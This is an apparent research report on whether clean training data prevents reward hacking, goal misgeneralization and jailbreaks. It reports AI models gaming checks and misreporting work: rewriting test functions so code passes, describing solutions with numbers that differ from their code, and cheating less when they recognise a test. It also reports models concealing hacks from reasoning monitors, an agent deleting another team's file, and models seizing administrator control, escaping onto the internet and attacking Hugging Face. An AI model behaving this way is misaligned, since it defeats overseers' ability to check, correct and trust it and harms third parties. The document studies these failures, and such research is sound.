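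Among ordinary players of the boat game, a high score and a good race probably go together. But during training, the agent tries far stranger behaviour than ordinary players, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which score and true performance rise together at first, then true performance collapses while the score keeps rising. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

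Like a lucky guess, a cheat can become common even if the model rarely tries it at first. If a programming problem is too hard for the model and it cheats on one attempt in sixteen, only that attempt scores above the group's average, so training makes only the cheat more likely. On an easy problem, honest solutions also earn full marks, so the cheat has no advantage. This may partly explain why some models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions. Kunvar Thaman found this pattern, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports it.

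### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation. Two reward functions are "hackable" if some pair of policies, π and π′, exists for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. In other words, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. If J₁ is the score used in training and J₂ is what the developer really wants, then moving from π to π′ improves the score and makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the score can never do harm.

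In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's score counts only the attic.

| What the robot cleans | Score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first plan scores higher but the owner prefers the second, so this pair of rewards is hackable. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen would be safe, because one uncounted room can never outweigh a counted one. A score that counts all three rooms equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3. The kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together, but cleaning those two still scores higher.

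The robot can choose from only eight fixed plans. The main theorem also covers policies that act at random, which make safe scores much harder to find. For example, the score that counts only the attic and the bedroom was safe for the eight plans, but it is not safe once random policies are allowed. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, its average score is 0.5 and its average worth to the owner is 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its score is 0 but it is worth 1. The score therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second is worth more to the owner.

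This happens because both totals are weighted sums of how often the robot does each thing. Unless one set of weights is a multiple of the other, some small change in those frequencies will raise the score and lower the value to the owner. For example, if the robot cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the score rises by 0.1 and the value to the owner falls by 0.1. A robot limited to eight fixed plans can't make that change, but one that acts at random can.

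The theorem therefore rules out most partial or simplified scores. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value, provided the available policies include a region where small changes are possible in every direction. But for almost any finite list of policies, a corrected version of a second theorem guarantees that a different, useful and unhackable score exists. The exception is a list whose policies all lie along a single line in how often they do each thing.

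A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it is closer to the robot that can act at random. The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never move from one to the other, so a language model won't necessarily hack its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict". Under it, a tiny disagreement counts as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues also call their definitions conservative. They cite an experimental study in which researchers deliberately built flawed scores, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

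The definition involves only an environment, a set of policies and two rewards, so cleaning a model's training text would not change the theorem.

### A loophole in a sound coding task

An experiment with Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, shows how quickly a model can find such a disagreement. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The problems and their tests were sound. To grade an answer, the system called a function named run_tests(), which contained the test cases. But the researchers deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace this function by defining its own run_tests() in its answer. A replacement that checked nothing would pass any program.

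The prompt included the function's name but no statement that the model could replace the function, and nobody showed it examples of cheating. Before this training, Qwen cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers had it write sixteen answers to each problem, so at the start of training only about one group of answers in seventy would have contained an attempt.

The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only the tests it had written. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. When the researchers trained the same model on the same problems with the loophole closed, cheating stayed near zero.

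This is almost the clean-data test in reverse, because the text stayed the same and only the grader changed. Qwen's pretraining text was surely not clean, and the model probably learned from it that a new definition of a function can replace an old one. But that is a true and useful fact about programming, so cleaning the text would not have removed it. The model trained without the loophole had presumably learned it too.

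The model still learned to cheat when the researchers used a prompt that explained run_tests() in more detail, so a misunderstanding of the function does not seem to fully explain the cheating. The cheating rate fell to about 21% of answers, but they ran this version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

They also tested two ways of stopping the cheating, using a detector that always identified hacks correctly. Penalizing hacks kept the hacking rate at about zero, while excluding them from training let it rise slowly to 0.9%. This rise is surprising because the model was no longer being trained on hacks. A likely reason is that the detector removed only answers that failed the real tests. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests stayed in training and reinforced the habit of replacing tests.

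### Honest answers that teach cheating

The usual explanation for reward hacking is that a faulty grader rewarded it during training. In 2025, another group of researchers tested whether a model trained only on honest answers could still learn to hack.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was deliberately wrong. For example, a test might state that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 20. A correct program fails such a test, so a program can pass only if it has a special rule for that input. The researchers counted any such rule as a hack.

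They built the training set in three steps:

1. They had the model write answers under an instruction to pass the tests even if it had to write special rules for wrong ones. Another language model judged which answers were hacks, and put the rate at 28%.
2. They generated ten answers to each problem, chose ones that were not hacks, filtered out any remaining hacks and inspected the result by hand. All the final answers were honest.
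3. They removed the instruction that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers under an ordinary prompt.

The important step is the third, in which answers from a model told to cheat were presented in training as responses to a neutral request. The researchers call this re-contextualization.

After training on honest answers under a changed prompt, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. A second copy, trained on honest answers with the original instruction still in the prompt, hacked less than before. Both copies learned from honest answers, so the difference came from the prompt. The first copy hacked nearly as much as a model given ordinary training on only hacks.

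The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the answers GPT-4o-mini had written. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning, in which a hidden trait passes only between copies of the same model, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may explain some of it.

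A strong objection to calling this data clean is that the written reasoning accompanying each answer often focused on the tests. According to the researchers' analysis, 50% of the reasoning texts mentioned test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them and 20% identified one as wrong. One text discussed adding a condition to get round the bad tests, but the program that followed was correct. Readers raised this objection, and one suggested that filtering could even select for such reasoning. On problems where cheating is awkward, the model may discuss cheating without doing it, so those answers pass the filter.

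On this view, the honest answers taught the model to think about cheating, and in some new cases it then cheated. The researchers largely agree, and argue that rewarding good outcomes may not be enough if the reasoning behind them is bad. One of them guessed that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

The deliberately wrong tests are another flaw in the data, and they gave the model an incentive to cheat. But they can't explain why hacking rose, because the copy that kept the original instruction trained on the same tests and hacked less.

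The experiment shows that perfect labels on the final answers are not enough to prevent reward hacking. It does not show that a model would hack after training on perfectly clean data. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version, and they say re-contextualization is "almost certainly not" why leading commercial models hack. Developers don't usually tell a model to cheat and then train it on only the honest answers, with the instruction deleted. But a developer who checks only the final answers could miss other ways in which training makes a model think about cheating.

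### Reward hacking at AI companies

Commercial training provides less controlled evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to hack rewards in environments taken from the company's real training. The researchers had also given the model documents that described the hacks and made them more likely, so the study doesn't show that it would have discovered them from clean text. The main finding, as Rogero summarises it, was that learning to hack greatly increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

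Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that cheats is following instructions. Re-contextualization does roughly the opposite by removing an instruction that explained the cheating, and the model learns to cheat without being asked. Both methods change what the model learns from the same answer by changing the prompt.

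Inoculation did not reliably prevent hacking in the LeetCode experiment, where some runs with it ended with little hacking and others with hacking in almost every answer. This doesn't directly conflict with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic measured whether hacking led to other misconduct, while the LeetCode experiment measured the hacking itself.

A flawed reward can also affect the examples that later models imitate. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, OpenAI explained that it had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that this model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on the resulting answers, which strengthened the habit. By then the goblins were in the training data, even in the narrow sense, but jokes about goblins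 are neither false nor harmful, and the habit began with the reward.

Closing one loophole may lead a model to look for another. Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub that agents had used to find answers, and the agents tried to get round the block with other commands. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software system for more than two months to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. Staff noticed in early July 2026, when the system crashed. They closed the holes and continued training, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. The models then broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test.

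### A penalty that hid the evidence

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, because a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, yet signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

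A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't say how much signs of hacking changed in that run, so we can't conclude that the penalty also caused the 26% rise.

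The developers wanted the penalty to reduce shortcuts, but the model could avoid part of it by mentioning fewer of them. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The mistake was in the choice of text to penalise, so changing the training problems would not have corrected it.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests how often models cheat while carrying out ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing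 a report.

The rates in late 2026 ranged from under 1% to more than 60%. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
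| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of Google's three models alone differ by more than 50 percentage points, so training a capable model doesn't inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. But the table can't show which part of the training made the difference, because Gray Swan measures behaviour in finished products and outsiders don't know which rewards produced it.

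Low rates of cheating on a test may also be misleading if the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment built to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

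peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. On the whole of peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan found the same rate for both. Some of Fable's cheating was also hard to spot. It described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, so peralice at first thought that the graders had made a mistake.

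Other tests have found widespread cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably report it. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard programming test. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The rates are not directly comparable because each group chose its own tasks and definition of cheating.

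Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recorded reward hacking in 80% of attempts at one task. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Those results predate the models in Gray Swan's table, but they make it hard to attribute the hacking to a simple misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

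### Is a faulty grader bad data?

In the LeetCode experiment, thousands of cheating answers received full marks during training. If a full mark means "this program solves the problem", those labels are false, and it is fair to say that the model learned from bad data, in the wide sense of training data. The experiment supports this view, because cheating stayed near zero when a perfect detector penalized every hack.

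Even the wide sense of "training data" doesn't include the grader, though, because the grader is a program. Every false label came from the same mistake, letting the model's answer replace the tests. A programmer could fix that mistake once, whereas someone correcting individual labels would have to continue for as long as training did. The bad labels also didn't exist until the model started cheating, so nobody could have removed them from the dataset beforehand.

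Calling all of this bad data also hides differences between the cases. Google's penalty accurately detected mentions of shortcuts, but it rewarded the model for not mentioning them. The "Nerdy" reward model gave high scores to harmless jokes. In the experiment with honest answers, every final answer was labeled correctly, and the model still learned to hack.

An audit of the text would have found little in most of these cases. In the LeetCode experiment, an auditor could have checked every problem and test and found nothing wrong. To find the fault, they would have had to read the grading code and notice the order in which it ran, or watch the model's answers during training. GPT-4o-mini's honest answers would have passed any check of the programs themselves. An auditor who also read the reasoning might have been suspicious, but would have needed the deleted instruction to understand where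 that reasoning came from. The main exception is the documents about hacking in Anthropic's study, which an auditor could have found in the text.

NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers using reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully, so that models don't settle on unintended solutions with a high reward. They have to design the grader carefully as well as the problems. This is hard to do completely, because a designer has to anticipate tricks that a model may be the first to find. For example, agents got round the Qwen Team's block.

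### Verdict

Cleaning the texts and worked examples that a model imitates would not prevent reward hacking. A small model learned to cheat on problems that had no errors because its grader had a loophole, and it did not cheat when the loophole was closed. Documents that describe hacks can make them more likely, but a model can find a hack without instructions.

If graded outputs count as training data, bad data often contributes to reward hacking, because cheating answers receive grades they don't deserve. Accurate grades would prevent much of the hacking, but not all of it. A model can still learn to hack from the reasoning behind honest answers, and the grades may accurately measure the wrong thing.

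## Goal misgeneralization from correct examples

A model could learn the wrong goal even if its grader rewarded it exactly when it did what the developer wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when the reward was correct in training, but the model keeps its abilities in a new setting and uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that meets all three. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from round to round, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering around obstacles and collecting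 penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it failed through incompetence instead, getting stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing usually earns about zero in this game, so the agent that competently pursued the wrong goal did worse than a stuck one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore warns that methods that usually help models cope with new situations may make goal misgeneralization worse by making the model better at pursuing the wrong goal.

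Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking in how the model scores on the training reward. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a model that hacks its reward scores highly, whereas a model with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can have both problems if its developers specify a goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes badly.

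"Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires. Langosco and colleagues tested on a small grid whether an agent's path was better explained by the agent heading for a destination or by it following a fixed rule for turning what it sees into a move. For a path to the place where the target used to be, −log p (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the path looked goal-directed. For a path on which the agent wandered until it met a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the fixed rule. The calculation is impractical in larger worlds, where researchers have to infer the goal from experiments.

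### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

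They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same with an invisible coin as with a visible one, so it was probably collecting coins only by bumping into them.

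The agent might have learned to head for the wall instead of to go right, since either goal would explain this behavior. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But a second part of the trained system, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same levels.

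Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent run past it far less often, and more variation reduced the problem further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Varying the training examples did not always correct the learned goal so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within an area around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

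In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and neither the training levels nor the reward specified which.

### Why checking each level finds nothing

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 levels, each with one coin worth one point. The table shows the highest score each of two rules could get, assuming both handle the obstacles perfectly.

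| Training levels | "Get the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end in all 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin at the right end in 980, elsewhere in 20 | 1,000 | 980 to 1,000 |

In the first row, the rules earn the same reward in every level. Checking the levels one at a time would reveal no fault, because in each one the agent can reach the coin and earns a point for touching it. Deleting some levels would not help either, because the ambiguity comes from what they all have in common and would remain in any subset.

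In the second row, the developer has moved 20 coins, so an agent that follows "go right" loses at most 20 points, or 2% of the total, and fewer if it runs into some of the moved coins. Training rarely reaches a perfect score, and an agent that ends training 2% short of one could have learned either rule.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Scores range from 0 to 1, and training counts as a success if the policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. If the share α of training levels that separate the right goal from a wrong one is no larger than ε, some policy can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as a success.

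The theorem shows only that the failure is possible. In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins was enough to prevent most of it. In three maze games built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the share needed under standard training was about 10% in two and 1% in the third. A developer therefore can't assume that a share that worked for one task will be enough for another.

### How training chooses between equal rules

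When two rules earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour wrong goals that are simpler than the right one, or that give the agent more frequent feedback. In one of their games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless.

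The starting model matters as well. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses at random among fixed policies. Policy i has a strength η_i, and the learner picks it with probability w_i, which is proportional to e^(η_i). Training to increase the average reward changes each strength at the rate

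w_i × (r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the policy's own average reward and r̄ is the learner's overall average.

Suppose the learner starts by going right 30% of the time, seeking the coin 10% of the time and wandering 60% of the time. Going right and seeking the coin each earn a reward of 1, and wandering earns 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.4. Both rewarded rules beat that average by 0.6, so the strength of "go right" rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and that of "get the coin" at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. "Go right" gains strength three times as fast because the learner tries it more often and so gets more reward for it. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that its lead keeps growing. In the formula for sycophancy, by contrast, a penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps two equally rewarded answers in their original proportions.

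Barzdukas and colleagues also showed this kind of selection in a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answered questions correctly if the prompt was marked A and refused if it was marked B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The fine-tuning examples included pointless refusals, so this is not a test with clean data, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like it. But the later reward was correct, and it still caused the model to stop correctly answering questions marked B.

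Chance can also determine which of several solutions that fit the training data a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues, whose fifty image classifiers differed only in their random seeds, give a simpler example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Case counts from this period can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to perfectly accurate simulated case counts from the early period, its forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting began.

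Language models trained on the same data can be almost equally accurate yet rely on stereotypes to different degrees. Researchers trained 100 versions of a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%. To measure reliance on stereotypes, they correlated each version's tendency to link professions with women with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so a company choosing among these versions by accuracy would not have known how much the one it chose relied on stereotypes.

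D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the data forces a failure because the most accurate model has to rely on a misleading cue. In those cases, identically trained models should all have the same defect. The coin agents all failed in the same way, but the data didn't force them to, since "get the coin" would have scored just as well. The learning process was strongly biased toward one of the rules. With the pronouns, the bias was weak enough for the random seed to matter.

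### From "What's 6?" to always choosing A

Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

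All ten examples followed the prompt's instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but they also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering". An example with no unknown variables would have distinguished the two rules, but the prompt didn't include one. The examples were in the prompt, so they were not strictly training data, but the ambiguity is the same.

A failure in InstructGPT, a commercial model, is harder to diagnose. OpenAI trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so giving informative answers earned the same reward as pursuing the intended goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the reward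 was wrong and the model learned what it was trained to do. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, and outsiders cannot settle it from the model's answer alone.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) recreated the coin problem in newer language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into correctly labeled multiple-choice questions and put every correct answer at option A. They trained ten small models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct choices. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

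Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 26% of these right and chose A 99% of the time. A copy trained on the same questions with shuffled answers got about 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Many of the models could still do the mathematics. When Qwen2.5 3B chose a wrong option, its written reasoning often led to the right one. A second language model, used as a judge, found this mismatch on 66% of the test questions, against 6% for the copy trained on shuffled answers. A check of only the last number in the reasoning found it on 19%, so the true rate is uncertain, but it rose sharply by either measure.

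The model's preference for option A also carried over to a choice unrelated to mathematics. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 1.5B to choose between a harmful act and honest work. It picked the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. They used a single prompt, repeated 50 times for each order, so the result is weak evidence about the model's values.

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, despite having the same training questions and rewards. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B learned the shortcut despite being larger than the 7B Qwen model. The one-sided questions made the failure possible, but whether it occurred depended on the model. All of these are small open models, and the training set was deliberately extreme. A developer would notice if every answer were A, but might miss a subtler pattern.

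### Searching for the levels that matter

Standard training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, so an agent can fail on rare levels with little effect on its average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an objective based on regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels where regret is greatest and trains the agent on those. Training aims to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible, so the method is called minimax regret.

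In the example with 20 moved coins, an agent that always goes right has an average regret of at most 2%. But in a level where it misses the coin, its regret is 100%. The adversary would keep choosing such levels, so "go right" would no longer be a good strategy. To come within 2% of the best result under this objective, the agent has to get within 2% of the best score in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that is close to optimal in this sense can't have learned the wrong goal, at least for the kinds of levels the adversary can choose.

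Practical versions of the method only approximate this. In a maze where the cheese was in the corner in 99% of training levels, agents from standard training went to the corner, while agents from all the regret-based methods found the cheese. When the separating levels were much rarer, the simpler methods failed too, because they could only repeat levels that had already come up. In the game with keys and chests, one of the more advanced methods did worse than standard training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, and the agent rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests. When the researchers supplied the exact best score, the method worked in all three games, even when only one in 100,000 levels was a separating level.

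The developer doesn't need to know the wrong goal in advance. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on separating levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is reliable there. Both are easy to arrange in a maze, where a program can move the cheese and check whether the mouse reaches it. They are much harder to arrange for an assistant that people may use for anything, because a reward is also most likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

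### When nobody can label the missing examples

Sometimes no person can grade the examples that would separate two goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report honestly what it has worked out about things its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most likely to be true.

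One example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The labels fit both the rule "say whether the code is correct" and the rule "say what the engineer would say". The rules give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Developers would most want the model's help with this code, but the engineer can't supply correct labels for it.

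Friedl and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method depends only on the model's behavior and has no preference among models that perform perfectly in training, it may produce a model that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one. Accurate labels still help, because they leave open the possibility that a model with the best training score is honest. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the model can learn, then by a second theorem every model with the best possible training score predicts the evaluator.

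The theorem shows that correct feedback on answers is not enough by itself to ensure honesty, but its scope is limited. It applies to idealised models that always choose the best action for their goal. It doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings, because they don't rely on behaviour alone. Real training methods also favour some rules over others, and the theorem would not apply to one that favoured honesty, though nobody knows how to guarantee that.

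### Is it a data problem after all?

*Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* concludes from the coin example that developers need to train on a diverse range of environments. The evidence that variety helps is strong. Because the researchers could identify exactly which levels were missing, the conclusion is also more specific than the truism that, for any failure, some dataset would have prevented it. The missing levels may not even need labels. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information, came to pursue the coin correctly.

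But the researchers knew what to add because they had created the gap. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can't anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety, because so many things stay constant throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, nearly always in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would have given the same results until the pandemic began. Somebody would have had to foresee the missing case to include it in the training data.

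The relevant information can also be in the data without having much effect. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. It was trained on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer rounds, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so collected fewer apples, although shields had never earned it points. Training on rounds of 100 steps fixed the problem.

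Adding the missing examples later may not fully undo the damage. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. Several recovered on mathematics, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects. Copies that had never seen the one-sided set chose A on 24–32% of those questions. A developer who tested only mathematics could have thought the problem was solved.

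### Verdict

Cleaning the texts and worked examples a model imitates would not prevent goal misgeneralization. The coin agent had no such examples to imitate, and the models that learned to choose A did so from mathematics questions whose given answers were all correct.

If training tasks count as training data, the data is often part of the cause because it lacks cases that would separate the right rule from the wrong one. Moving a few coins or shuffling the answers would have prevented much of the failure. Checking the examples for errors would not have helped, because they were already correct. The learning process is also a cause, because it produced the wrong rule when the right one fitted the data equally well. Where no evaluator can recognise the right answer, nobody can provide correct examples to cover the missing cases.

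## Jailbreaks and prompt injection after data filtering

Refusal training can be ambiguous in the same way as the coin levels. Developers teach an assistant to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Even if every pair is correct, the pairs can fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests that look like these". A model that has learned the second rule will refuse familiar harmful requests but may comply with unfamiliar ones.

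### Why refusals fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two causes. One is that developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims usually agree but can conflict. An attacker can look for a prompt where they conflict, so that a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues shows how this could happen even if every reward is right. Suppose refusing a harmful request earns a reward 3 higher than complying, with β = 1. If the starting model refuses 30% of the time, training multiplies the odds of refusal by e³, or about 20, and the model then refuses about 90% of the time. If the starting model refuses a reworded request 1% of the time, the same reward raises that to only about 17%. The reward correctly favoured refusal in both cases, but the penalty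 for drifting kept the model near its starting point. Wei and colleagues similarly conclude that the root of the conflict is "likely the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size".

The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model learns to understand many languages, formats and styles from pretraining text, but the examples of refusal are far fewer and mostly look like ordinary requests. This gap can grow as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from some unusual inputs only because it couldn't understand them, whereas the more capable GPT-4 understood them and often answered.

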